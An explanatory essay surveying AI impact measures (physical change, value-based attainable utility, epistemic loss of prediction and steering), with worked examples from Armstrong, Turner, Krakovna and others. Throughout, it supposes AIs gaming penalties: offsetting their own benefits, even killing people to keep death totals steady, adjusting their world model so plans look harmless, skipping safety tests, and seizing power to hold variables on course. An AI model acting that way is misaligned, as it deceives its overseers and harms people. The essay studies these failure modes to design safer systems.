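# Judging AI impact by physical change or by loss of human ability to predict and steer

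## What an impact measure is, and three ways to define impact

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI's action affects the world. Researchers in AI safety study such rules mostly as a way to make capable machines cautious. The designer gives the AI a task and takes points off for impact, so that the AI has a reason to do the task and otherwise leave things roughly as they were. The hard part is defining impact, which can mean physical change, change in how well people can achieve what they value, or loss of people's ability to foresee, understand and steer events. An AI that avoids impact in one sense may still cause it in another.

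### Why anyone would penalise impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. The quickest route goes through a vase of water. Because the reward doesn't include the vase, the robot in effect values it at zero and will probably knock it over to save even a little time. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also damage the electrical socket, the paint on the walls, or something else the designer didn't anticipate. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change the AI causes that its stated objective neither requires nor forbids.

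*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits what the designer wants into a part about the task and a part about everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write down, because the designer has been thinking about the task. The other part has to cover the rest of the world, and nobody can list everything that matters there. But people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute for that list. The penalty assumes that large changes are usually bad, so it sometimes discourages good ones. For example, if an AI found a free way to take carbon dioxide out of the air while doing its job, a plain impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

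Impact measures are more appealing for very powerful systems. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. An AI that can do this can also do many other things. An impact measure is an attempt to define "do nothing else" without listing every disaster in advance.

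### The general form

Most proposals share one formula, whose terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Suppose a room has a lamp whose switch is in the hall outside. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "switch up, lamp lit". An *action* is something the agent can do, such as flipping the switch or leaving it alone. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, such as "flip the switch whenever the lamp is off". Often the agent can't see the whole state, which researchers call *partial observability*. For example, an agent in the hall with the door shut can see the switch but has to guess whether the lamp is lit.

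In these terms, the AI tries to maximise

score = task reward − λ × (difference between the actual state and the baseline state)

where λ (lambda) is a weight that fixes how many points each unit of impact costs. Some invented numbers show what it does. Say the robot's short route earns 10 points and has an impact of 5, since it moves the box and breaks the vase. The long route earns 9 points and has an impact of 1, for the box alone. Standing still earns nothing and changes nothing. With λ at zero the robot takes the short route. With λ at 1 the scores are 5, 8 and 0, and the robot walks round the vase. With λ at 10 even the long route comes out at −1, so the robot stands still.

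Here any weight between 0.25 and 9 gives the right behaviour, but the range may be narrower in real tasks. Designers usually start with a high weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down can take the AI from doing nothing to doing harm. *LCO* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, still uses the same form of formula, with a reward for progress on the user's request minus a penalty for side effects at every step.

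To turn the formula into a working penalty, a designer has to choose a baseline, a measure of difference, and a model that predicts effects.

The *baseline* is the course of events against which an action's impact is measured. The obvious choice is the state of the world when the AI was switched on. But this gives the AI a reason to undo changes that happen naturally or that other people make. If you move a chair, the robot gains by moving it back. A better choice is the world as it would have been had the AI never acted. This removes the reason to move the chair back, but it can give the AI a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. After collecting the reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it. Researchers call this offsetting.

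One way to stop unwanted offsetting is to reset the comparison at every step, measuring each action against doing nothing from then on. This works in the belt example, but it also removes offsetting that people would want. Suppose a robot on its way to the shops opens the front door, letting in a draught that will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. The step-by-step baseline penalises the robot for the vase when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing the door. Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety when the AI is driving a car into a bend. Lindner and colleagues count the choice of a baseline as an unsolved problem, and the step-by-step version doesn't seem to solve it.

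The *measure of difference* determines which pairs of states count as far apart. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either a constant feature of the room or something that is always changing, depending on how the designer describes it. Most of the disagreement about what impact is concerns which measure to use.

An impact measure also needs a *predictive model*, because an AI can be penalized only for effects that it, or someone, can predict. Outside toy problems, the AI sees only part of the world, so it has to estimate both the baseline and the impact from an imperfect model. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI's idea of low impact may diverge from ours as its model improves, and that the AI can gain by adjusting the model until its plans look harmless. Restricting the penalty to foreseeable effects seems sensible, since any movement may alter next year's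 weather. But an entry titled *low impact* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raises the question of whether it would then be fine to release a poison as long as you don't know whom it will hurt.

### One changed password, judged three ways

Suppose that someone changes the password to your email account while you are asleep.

On the **physical conception**, impact is the amount of change in the state of the world, such as matter moved or data altered. When a server overwrites a short string of characters, the physical change is smaller than when you boil a kettle. The total grows if the measure also includes the consequences, such as your phoning the bank and driving to the office, so anyone using a physical measure has to decide how far ahead to look.

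On the **value-based conception**, impact is change in how well people can achieve what they value. The same password change on an email server can therefore have different impacts. The impact is large if your invoices, photographs and bank reset links all run through the account, and close to nothing if you abandoned the account years ago. If your sister changed the password because you asked her to keep you off email until your exams were over, the impact is large and in your favour.

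The **epistemic conception** defines impact as loss of people's ability to predict, understand and steer what happens. Suppose a thief changes your email password. You expected it to work this morning, and it doesn't. You can't tell from the error message whether you mistyped, the site is down or someone has got in, and you can't get into the account to fix it. If the thief leaves your phone logged in, you can still read and send mail. A value-based measure that looks only at today may then report almost no impact, while one that looks at the coming month may report a lot. On the epistemic conception you have already lost something, because you are mistaken about who controls the account.

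All of these verdicts depend on the baseline. If your employer's system was going to force a new password on you that night anyway, the intruder may have changed little compared with that baseline.

### Predicting, understanding and steering

The epistemic conception combines the abilities to predict, understand and steer events, but a person can have some of these without the others. If your IT department tells you on Monday that it will replace everyone's password on Friday for security reasons, you can predict and understand the change but can't prevent it. If you're locked out of your account and use a recovery link to get back in, without knowing what went wrong, you can steer without understanding. If you find a log the next day and learn from it who did what, you understand an event you didn't predict.

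*Legibility* is the usual word for how far people can follow what an AI is doing and why. Amodei and colleagues sketched an early version called "goal transparency", which treats an agent's actions as a code for its goal and trains the agent so that an outside observer can decode the goal from the actions. They suspected that actions with many side effects would be harder to decode, so requiring legibility would also reduce side effects. It might, but a legible goal can still be harmful, as when a thief takes over someone's email for a purpose anyone could guess.

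Steering fits the word "epistemic" (related to knowledge) less well than the other two, because a person can know exactly what is coming and still be unable to change it. But it is connected to them, since people who can't foresee or follow events have little basis for deciding how to steer.

The same concerns appear in practical rules for AI agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists sending emails, deleting files and expanding permissions among the side effects that a model should minimise. It warns against "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad outcomes that the user didn't expect, so the warning is partly about the user's ability to predict. It also calls for actions that are easy to reverse and legible enough for authorised people to monitor the model and intervene. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional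 emails deleted and unread newsletters cancelled. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, which leaves the inbox just as tidy while letting the user change their mind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 revision moved the rule on side effects from "root", the document's highest level of authority, to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. A new section also requires models to make their actions legible and actively support oversight, correction and shutdown.

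### Uncertainty and control in bits

Prediction and steering have standard mathematical measures, both counted in bits. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten falls between them, at about 0.47 bits.

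*Mutual information* is the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. It equals the entropy of the first thing minus the entropy that remains once you know the second. In the light switch example, we can assume the switch is equally likely to be up or down. If the lamp always follows the switch, you can know the lamp's state by looking at the switch, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If someone has cut the wire, it is 0. If the wiring is faulty and the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, looking at the switch leaves 0.47 bits of doubt, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

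If the switch is your action and the lamp is the result, this measures steering. Your old password gave you one bit of steering because you could open the inbox or leave it closed. After the change, the inbox stays closed whatever you type, so you lose that bit.

Bits have limits as a measure of control. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses carries at most one bit, as Amodei and colleagues noted, and so does the switch for a bedside lamp. The count also depends on what people actually do. If you never touch a working switch, its position is certain, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is 0 even though you could turn the lamp on at any time. Empowerment avoids this second problem by measuring the most information that an agent's actions *could* carry about the states that follow.

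### Measures that need no knowledge of human values

Much of the early work on impact measures aimed at a definition that an AI could apply without knowing what people want. Another Alignment Forum entry, *value laden*, explains why using the example of an AI asked to cure cancer without any important side effects. One cure raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, which probably nobody would mind. Another raises serotonin by 5 per cent and alters the patient's moods, which matters a good deal to people. The chemistry alone doesn't show that the second change is the important one, so "important side effect" is *value-laden*, meaning that it can't be determined without knowing what people want.

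"Any side effect at all" might be simpler to specify than the side effects people care about, even though it covers more. The entry compares this to a library of every possible book, which can be described in one sentence, while describing a library that holds a single book requires giving that book's text. The AI could check with a human operator about any effects that remained. Another reason to cover all side effects is that people want an impact penalty largely in case they have got the AI's values wrong. If the penalty relies on the same knowledge of values, the two are likely to fail together.

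A related aim is to make a measure *goal-agnostic*, meaning that its definition doesn't assume which goals a person has. For example, you can count the rooms someone can still enter without knowing why they would want to enter them. Attainable utility, which is how well an agent can expect to do at a given goal from its current state, can also be goal-agnostic if the designer averages it over many different goals.

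Some of the same researchers doubt that impact measures can leave out human values for long. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No choice of λ fixes this. The penalty treats all waste alike, so the plant either stands idle or may release poison. Naiff and Goel accept that a useful measure has to draw on what people care about, but argue that this may still be easier than teaching an AI the whole of human values. They observe that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was high-impact, but not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, the AI can use the higher estimate.

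The physical conception is the one most plausibly free of values. The value-based conception defines impact in terms of values, so using it requires either knowledge of people's goals or a stand-in such as the average over many goals. It is less clear whether the epistemic conception is free of values. Whether people foresaw an event doesn't depend on whether they wanted it, but nobody can foresee everything, or wishes to, so someone has to decide which events people ought to be able to predict and steer.

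Developers of today's language models, by contrast, rely on the model's own understanding of what people want. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 revision, models "need to understand human intentions and values" to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The 2025 rule on side effects already depended on this understanding, since a model can't avoid bad surprises without some idea what its user would find bad.

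## Painting every car pink: impact as physical change

Suppose someone tells a very capable AI to paint every car in the world pink, with as little other impact as possible. The AI could hire painters with spray guns, or it could release microscopic machines that coat the cars and then keep copying themselves. Yudkowsky uses this example in *low impact* to show how hard it is to define a small impact. An impact penalty should make the AI choose the painters. On the physical conception, this is because the machines change more of the world, so the designer has to define "more".

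### Counting what changes

The simplest way to measure a plan's impact is to list everything that can vary, such as the colour of each car and the position of each atom, and count how many items the plan changes. This seems to give the right ranking, since the machines change far more things than the painters, who change little besides the cars.

But when you twitch your thumb, its atoms pull slightly differently on everything around them, and the difference eventually reaches atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Even an AI that decides to do nothing moves some electrons in deciding. Every plan therefore alters everything in its future and gets the same count, so the penalty is equal for all plans and can't affect which one wins. Suppose the machines earn 10 points because they miss no car, and the painters earn 9. If there are a million things to alter and the penalty is one point for each,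 the scores are 10 − 1,000,000 and 9 − 1,000,000, and the machines still win by one point.

Testing might not reveal this problem. An early version of the AI may have a rough model of the world in which paint affects cars and little else, so the count works. As the AI becomes more capable, it learns enough physics to work out that everything affects everything, and from then on it behaves as if it had no penalty.

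### Measuring how far things move

A better measure takes account of how much each thing changes. You could add up how far every atom ends up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing, so that a thumb twitch starts out counting for almost nothing. Even the word "atom" needs care, because an AI that came to describe the world in quarks might find no atoms to add up and report zero impact. The definition needs a distance that makes sense in whatever terms the AI uses:

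impact of a plan = expected distance between the outcome of the plan and the outcome of doing nothing

"Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the AI assigns to each. Nobody has written down such an all-purpose distance, but *low impact* supposes that someone has and considers what an AI would then do if its task were to cure cancer.

One problem is that weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. A van delivering the new medicine stirs the air, and eventually nearly every molecule in the atmosphere is in a different place than it would have been. The distance for the atmosphere is then near its maximum, so it would increase very little if the AI also caused a hurricane on purpose.

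The AI can also lower its penalty by cancelling the benefits of its own work. A cancer cure reduces the number of people who die each year below what it would have been if the AI had done nothing, so the AI lowers its penalty by killing enough other people to bring the total back up. With the pink cars, it could interfere with people's eyesight so that nobody notices the colour. The robot that put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt was offsetting in the same way.

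Exempting whatever follows from completing the task would exempt too much. It would cover the lower death rate that follows from the cure, but if the AI paints the cars with self-copying machines, it would also cover their spread. The designer wants to exempt drivers' surprise at their pink cars and still penalise machines that consume bystanders. Calling one consequence fine and the other bad would bring back the human values that the measure was supposed to do without.

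Yudkowsky considers exempting only the consequences shared by most ways of doing the task. Almost any way of painting a car pink will surprise its owner, and very few destroy the world. But people don't always want the typical consequences. If most ways of shutting down a nuclear plant release some radioactivity, the AI should still try to release none.

The distance also gives the AI a reason to keep the world on the course it would have taken if the AI had done nothing. People's reactions to the AI push events off that course, so it might edit its programmers' minds to make them act as they would have acted anyway, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected path. It might also put a weather-control system in the pink paint so that its next job won't disturb the weather. These plans can lower the measured impact, but they take enormous power.

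Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noticed another loophole in the comparison with doing nothing. Suppose two AIs share the painting job, and each would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each AI correctly calculates that the cars would end up pink without it, so it scores its own impact as close to zero, even though together they repaint every car in the world.

### Billions of coarse variables

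Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to avoid the problem of chaos by comparing probabilities instead of positions. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of that, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but many other small things could have swung such a close election, and nobody had reason beforehand to think that apricots would help Alice more than Bob. If impact means a change in probabilities, the breakfast has almost no impact.

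Their baseline is the world in which the AI never starts. To make this baseline definite, they send the signal that switches on the AI through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI can then compare its forecasts for a world where the signal got through and a world where it didn't.

These forecasts can't be about exact states of the world, because no exact state has the AI both running and switched off. So Armstrong and Levinstein sort states into cells using a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they match on every variable. The penalty R is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

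R = max over cells |P(cell, if the AI is on) − P(cell, if the AI is off)|

In an invented example, the only variable is whether the Shanghai exchange closes up, closes down or fails to open. With the AI off, the chances are 50, 49 and 1 per cent. If the AI hires painters, the chances are 51, 48 and 1 per cent, so R is 0.01. If it releases machines that will probably overrun the city, the chances are 5, 5 and 90 per cent, so R is 0.89.

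An AI could easily protect one variable while wrecking everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want millions or billions of variables, so that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The designers don't have to measure these variables or define them perfectly; the closing numbers, for example, can be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. They must leave out anything that directly reveals the AI, such as its own electricity use, though the whole county's may be fine.

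With that many variables, the formula above seems to need a change. Two lotteries with a million tickets each and no ticket in common are completely different, yet the probability of drawing any given ticket differs between them by only one in a million. In the same way, billions of variables divide the future into so many cells that each one is very unlikely with or without the AI, so R can be tiny even if the AI causes a catastrophe. Adding up the differences over all the cells would avoid this. Armstrong had suggested such a sum in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012).

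A critic commenting on that post predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and return the variables to the course they would have taken without the AI. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. Armstrong's designs cap the task reward, for instance by rewarding paper clips only up to the thousandth. If the whole task earns at most one point, the AI does better by doing nothing than by carrying out a plan with a penalty of more than one point. The designers then only have to make sure that releasing the nanotechnology reliably incurs a penalty above that limit.

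This reply seems right as long as some variable registers the nanotechnology before the AI controls the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI already running the world could set them all to any values, so the cells have to detect a takeover as it begins. The date of the comparison also matters. A comment on *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, a later post about the same approach, points out that if the comparison comes after 50 years, the AI could run amok for 49 and spend the last year undoing the changes. Penalising the largest difference at any moment would remove that option.

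### Whether anyone could tell

Armstrong and Levinstein's other proposals measure how much you would learn by finding out whether the AI had been on. If the AI took over the world, you would learn more about the future from knowing it had been on than from almost any other fact. You would learn almost nothing if it had only filtered some spam.

One version uses a large collection of utility functions, which are rules for scoring how good an outcome is. The AI calculates the expected score under each rule if it is turned on and if it is left off, given various other facts about the world, and its impact is the largest gap between the two. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having a superintelligence choose a class of rules likely to contain everything humans may care about. This makes the measure no longer purely physical and closer to relative reachability, a later measure based on which situations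 an agent can still bring about.

Another version equates low impact with being undetectable. If someone lived in 19th-century London and left no record, they probably had little impact. Similarly, an AI has low impact if the evidence available in, say, 50 years doesn't show whether it ever ran. An ideal observer with all the evidence might always find some trace, so Armstrong and Levinstein ask how much of it the observer would need. The observer looks at a growing random sample until the evidence is ten times as probable on one hypothesis ("the AI ran" or "it didn't") as on the other. The smaller the sample needed, the larger the impact. If an AI rebuilt the planet, for example, a very small sample would be enough.

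Both versions are about what an observer could learn, which brings them close to the epistemic conception. But the undetectability test conflicts with that conception in one way. People can follow what an AI is doing only if it leaves evidence, and under this test evidence counts as impact. Suppose an intruder reads all your email, covers their tracks and never acts on what they read. The test assigns this almost no impact because nobody can tell it happened, but on the epistemic conception, being unable to tell is part of what is wrong.

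### Letting the AI be useful

Every car turning pink would be hard to miss, so an AI under any of these penalties has a strong reason not to paint them. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that even a modest success could count as high impact, because people would report that an AI had done something, and the news might affect economic policy or later AI research. They propose exempting the effect the designers want from the penalty, since people can usually describe the good they want much better than all the harm they want to avoid.

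Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random device makes the choice if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The designers compute the penalty only for worlds in which it did. The AI then has to keep the world similar to one in which a random pick won, which would happen one time in a thousand. The owners get rich, and the world otherwise looks as if they had been lucky.

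Another scheme uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one, and each calculates its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss even with one correct coordinate, so each AI calculates that giving the correct coordinate has little impact. With both AIs on, the laser hits. The scheme deliberately uses the loophole from the example of the two car-painting AIs, but it fails if Alice and Bob can move around and notice each other.

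Neither scheme seems able to help with the cars. The stock-picking scheme needs a comparison world in which the good result happened without the AI. A lucky stock pick is easy to imagine, but a world in which every car turned pink by chance is so strange that resembling it wouldn't guarantee much.

### Counting only foreseeable effects

To count only foreseeable effects, Armstrong recommends in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the worlds with and without the AI switched on be forecast separately, and the forecasts then compared. Suppose the AI can predict that switching it on will move next year's hurricane, but not where. If it forecasts the *difference* between the two worlds directly, it will be sure that the difference is large. If it forecasts each world separately, every town has the same chance of a hurricane in both, so the difference between the forecasts is zero. A commenter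 compared this to a coin toss, where what you do today may change how the coin lands tomorrow but the odds stay even.

Another commenter imagined an AI that can foresee more. You ask it a mathematical question, it answers "yes", and reading the answer makes you sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI foresees this, so it breaks out and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane. The example is far-fetched, because an AI would have to know almost everything else about the atmosphere to trace a hurricane to a sneeze. But the AI could just as well foresee an ordinary benefit, like fewer deaths from cancer, and have the same reason to cancel it.

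The poison objection in *low impact* is that this patch conflates the world with someone's knowledge of it. Suppose an AI dumps waste into the reservoir of a town of 10,000 people, which will kill 100 of them, and nobody can tell which. Measured separately for each resident, the impact is a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of dying, which may look small. Including the number of deaths in the town adds a difference of about 100 more than expected. The objection works against a measure that considers people one at a time, but not against one that includes totals. Armstrong and Levinstein's cells should register the poison too, if deaths are among the variables and the differences are added up.

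Adding the death total to the list would expose the poisoning, but it would also bring back the problem of the cancer-curing AI, which kills people to keep that total steady.

The objection is harder to answer if the AI doesn't know that the waste is poisonous. Its forecasts with and without the dumping are then the same in every way that matters to the town, so the poison adds nothing to the penalty. A safety test could only make the penalty larger, so the AI has a reason not to run one. The designers could base the penalty on the effects a careful investigator would have foreseen, but they would have to decide how careful the investigator should be. On the epistemic conception, the same ignorance is part of the harm. The residents can no longer predict whether their water will make them ill, which is a loss even before anyone drinks it.

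### The case for a physical measure

Even so, physical measures have the advantage of needing no theory of human values. The air pressure in Dhaka, for example, can be defined without any ethics. Omissions may also matter less. A list of forbidden harms fails if the AI finds a harm that isn't on it, but a list of a billion physical variables can leave out most of what people care about and still work, as long as any catastrophe changes at least one of them.

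A physical measure could also be useful without being a penalty. The AI could use it to list the large effects of its plan in order of size, then ask its operators about them. For the cancer cure, the list might include patients noticing they feel better, hospitals losing income and the population rising. The operators approve these effects, and the AI minimizes all others. If the plan for the pink cars involved self-copying machines, their spread should appear near the top of the list. The measure only has to include every effect that people would think of as large, whether good or bad.

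The operators also have to get through the list. In the comments on *low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines ten checkers who can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. They would check 440 items and miss a catastrophe that was 1,000th on the list. Yudkowsky was answering a critic who preferred to train the AI to predict which changes people would call problematic. The critic argued that such an AI could still fall back on the size of a change. If one big change in a hundred had proved important, it could give each new big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. Yudkowsky expected too many false alarms, and didn't want to rely on a safety system whose workings nobody understood. Language models have since become good at predicting what people would object to, which helps the critic's case, but researchers still can't fully explain how the models make those predictions.

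The limit on how much operators can check is also a problem for physical rankings. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument of Armstrong's in which an AI's work leaves the Earth very slightly unbalanced, which noticeably shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. A ranking by mass moved would put that effect far above the death of every human. Operators reading down the list would see the changes to the planets' orbits, and probably many movements of air and seawater, before they reached the deaths. Better variables would give a better order, but to choose them the designers need some idea of what the operators would want to know.

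## Money moved out of reach: impact as change in what people can achieve

Suppose someone moves a large pile of money from beside you to the moon, and later to Alpha Centauri, the star system nearest the Sun. The first move leaves you unable to spend the money, so the second makes no further difference to what you can buy. But a measure based on distance gives the second move nearly all of the impact, because it is about a hundred million times as long as the first.

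AI safety researcher Alex Turner used an example of this kind in a 2019 series of illustrated essays that argued against the physical conception of impact. The version here follows Kaj Sotala's restatement in a comment on one of them, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. Sotala pointed out that small moves can also be unimportant. If the pile is fifty steps in front of you and someone carries it to fifty steps behind you, you just turn round. People treat nearby positions as "within reach" and distant ones as "out of reach", and a move matters when it takes the money from one group of positions to the other.

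### Why physical difference isn't enough

Turner accepts that something physical has to change before anything can matter to anyone. But a physical change alone isn't enough for impact. If someone shuffled stars that nobody could ever visit, the universe would be in a very different state, but nobody would be worse off.

How much an event matters also depends on who and where you are. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a big deal to commuters who are late for work and to hardly anyone else. If the Sun exploded, it would matter to almost anyone on Earth, whatever they wanted from life, but not to an alien asleep near another star. Impact also depends on expectations. Someone who had grown up expecting the Sun to explode would find it a big deal to learn that it wouldn't.

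Turner concludes that an event's impact on you is the change in your ability to get what you want:

impact on you = how well you can now expect to do − how well you could have expected to do otherwise

Each of these terms is an attainable utility. In one of Turner's illustrations, your utility is the number of dollars you have, and your attainable utility is how many more you could get within a year if you acted as well as possible. The trip to the moon lowers your attainable utility, but the trip to Alpha Centauri does not change it.

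Turner had earlier thought that impact depended on what objects turn into, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. He later gave himself three minutes to find counterexamples. His list included losing your keys, getting locked in a room and failing an important exam, none of which involves an object turning into something else.

He also argued that changing people's picture of physics doesn't change how big a deal something feels to them. A $20,000 bonus feels like equally good news whether or not you know what anything is made of, which suggests that people aren't comparing physical descriptions when they judge how big a deal something is. But this is evidence about feelings, and a designer could accept it and still want a physical penalty for an AI, because air pressure is easier to define than what people want.

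Readers looked for cases where the definition did not match the feeling of impact. One mentioned a taxi driver who learns where the customer is going. The news changes everything the driver does for the next half hour, though one address is no better than another. Another imagined the destruction of a distant planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancelled out. Turner replied that neither case felt impactful to him in the sense he meant, only like learning a fact. He granted that his definition was close to a tautology, but thought it worth stating because it had been overlooked in nearly all earlier work.

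A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* gave another defense of physical measures. A useful AI doesn't track every air molecule. Its model of the world gives weight to whatever affects its plans, including people, so the designer could measure differences within that model. This would avoid counting molecules, but the model reflects the needs of the AI's task. If a robot carries boxes, its model has to include a vase as an obstacle, but not the fact that the vase was a present from your grandmother.

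### Counting the situations that stay reachable

Turner's definition built on an earlier measure called relative reachability, which counts the states an AI can still bring about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed this measure as an improvement on a simpler rule that penalises an AI when it can no longer return to the baseline state. Under the simpler rule, one irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one of a hundred vases gets no further penalty for breaking the rest.

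Their measure first gives a number to how easily the AI can get from one state, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ under any policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y

Here γ (gamma) is a discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count as less reachable. With γ at 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. With γ at exactly 1, only the chance of ever getting there counts. The penalty is then

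penalty = (1 / number of states) × Σ over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Every state that has become harder to reach adds to the total, and a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Suppose a robot is in a room with ten squares to stand on and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes 20 possible states. The robot can reach all 20 while the vase is whole, since it can break the vase later, but only ten once the vase is broken. With γ at 1, breaking the vase has a penalty of 10/20, or 0.5, and walking around it has a penalty of 0.

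The measure also ranks the two moves correctly. Suppose you could carry the money to any of 100 places near your home, and the only other places it could be are the moon and Alpha Centauri. Moving it to the moon puts 100 of the 102 possible positions out of your reach, for a penalty of about 0.98. Moving it from there to Alpha Centauri puts only the moon position out of reach, for a penalty of about 0.01. The second penalty is above zero because the measure counts every position equally, even the one on the moon, which was no use to you.

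Counting all states equally has a worse effect when several things break, because each breakage adds less to the penalty than the one before. Each object that can be whole or broken doubles the number of states, so each breakage halves the number still reachable. The first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues want a robot cook to break eggs for an omelette, because the task reward outweighs the penalty, but still to avoid breaking a vase. After three broken eggs, breaking the vase adds only 0.0625. They suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most and learning the weights from human feedback. This might help, but it would make the measure depend on human values.

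The measure was tested on simulated robots in small grids. In one grid, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side. The robot with the simpler rule took the shortest path, and the robot with relative reachability took the longer one. In another grid, set in a sushi restaurant, a robot with the starting-state baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it, because eating the sushi would have made every state with sushi in it unreachable. With a do-nothing baseline, the robot left the dish alone.

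The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds like these.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Relative reachability doesn't explain why unreachable states are bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, offer a reason, which is that people may want the AI to do something else afterwards. Today the robot carries a box, and tomorrow somebody may want it to put flowers in the vase. Their method gives the AI a bonus for staying able to do such tasks:

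bonus = β × D × Σ over possible tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is now the number of steps the AI would need to finish that task. The weight β sets the importance of later tasks relative to the current one. D is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. Since nobody knows which task will come next, the method treats every state as an equally likely goal.

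This bonus alone gives the AI a reason to take away someone's lunch, because a future task might involve the food. To prevent this, the method compares the AI with an imaginary copy that has done nothing so far, and the AI gets credit for a later task only if both could finish it. In a world without chance events, if the AI needs n steps and the idle copy needs m, the credit is γ raised to the larger of n and m. If γ is 0.9 and the idle copy needs five steps, the AI gets 0.59 whether it needs three steps or five, and 0.43 if it needs eight. The AI gets no credit for saving the lunch if the person would have eaten it while the idle copy did nothing.

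Krakovna and colleagues prove that in worlds without chance events, an AI with this bonus and no task can do no better than follow the baseline. In such worlds, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Because the idle copy never acts, the AI has a reason to close the front door against the draught, but it may also put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The robot with discounted reachability and this baseline did this in the 2018 paper's tests.

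### Preserving attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation counts goals instead of states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI with one task and a set of auxiliary goals. It never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, but it loses points for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

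score = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the total reward the AI could expect on goal i if it took the action now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Dividing by the sum turns the penalty into a share of everything the AI could achieve, so the penalty is the same whether the designer scores goals out of ten or out of a thousand.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase and sweeping the floor, and a robot that stands still could expect 10 points on each. If it smashes the vase, it can expect 0 for the flowers and 8 for the floor, which now has shards on it. The total change is 12 out of 20, or 0.6. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner used in his main experiments, a short route that smashes the vase and is worth 1 point scores about 0.60. A longer route around the vase that is worth 0.95 points and lowers the expected score on each auxiliary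 goal by 0.1 scores about 0.94, so the robot takes the longer route.

Relative reachability is a special case of this approach. It uses one auxiliary goal per state, each giving one point for reaching that state, and counts only losses.

Each trial in Turner's experiments used thirty random goals instead of sensible ones about flowers or floors. A computer made each goal by giving every state of a small grid a random score between 0 and 1. The robots still behaved cautiously, even with only five random goals. This works because many goals have means in common. If a crate is stuck in a corner, the robot can't pursue any goal that requires the crate to be elsewhere.

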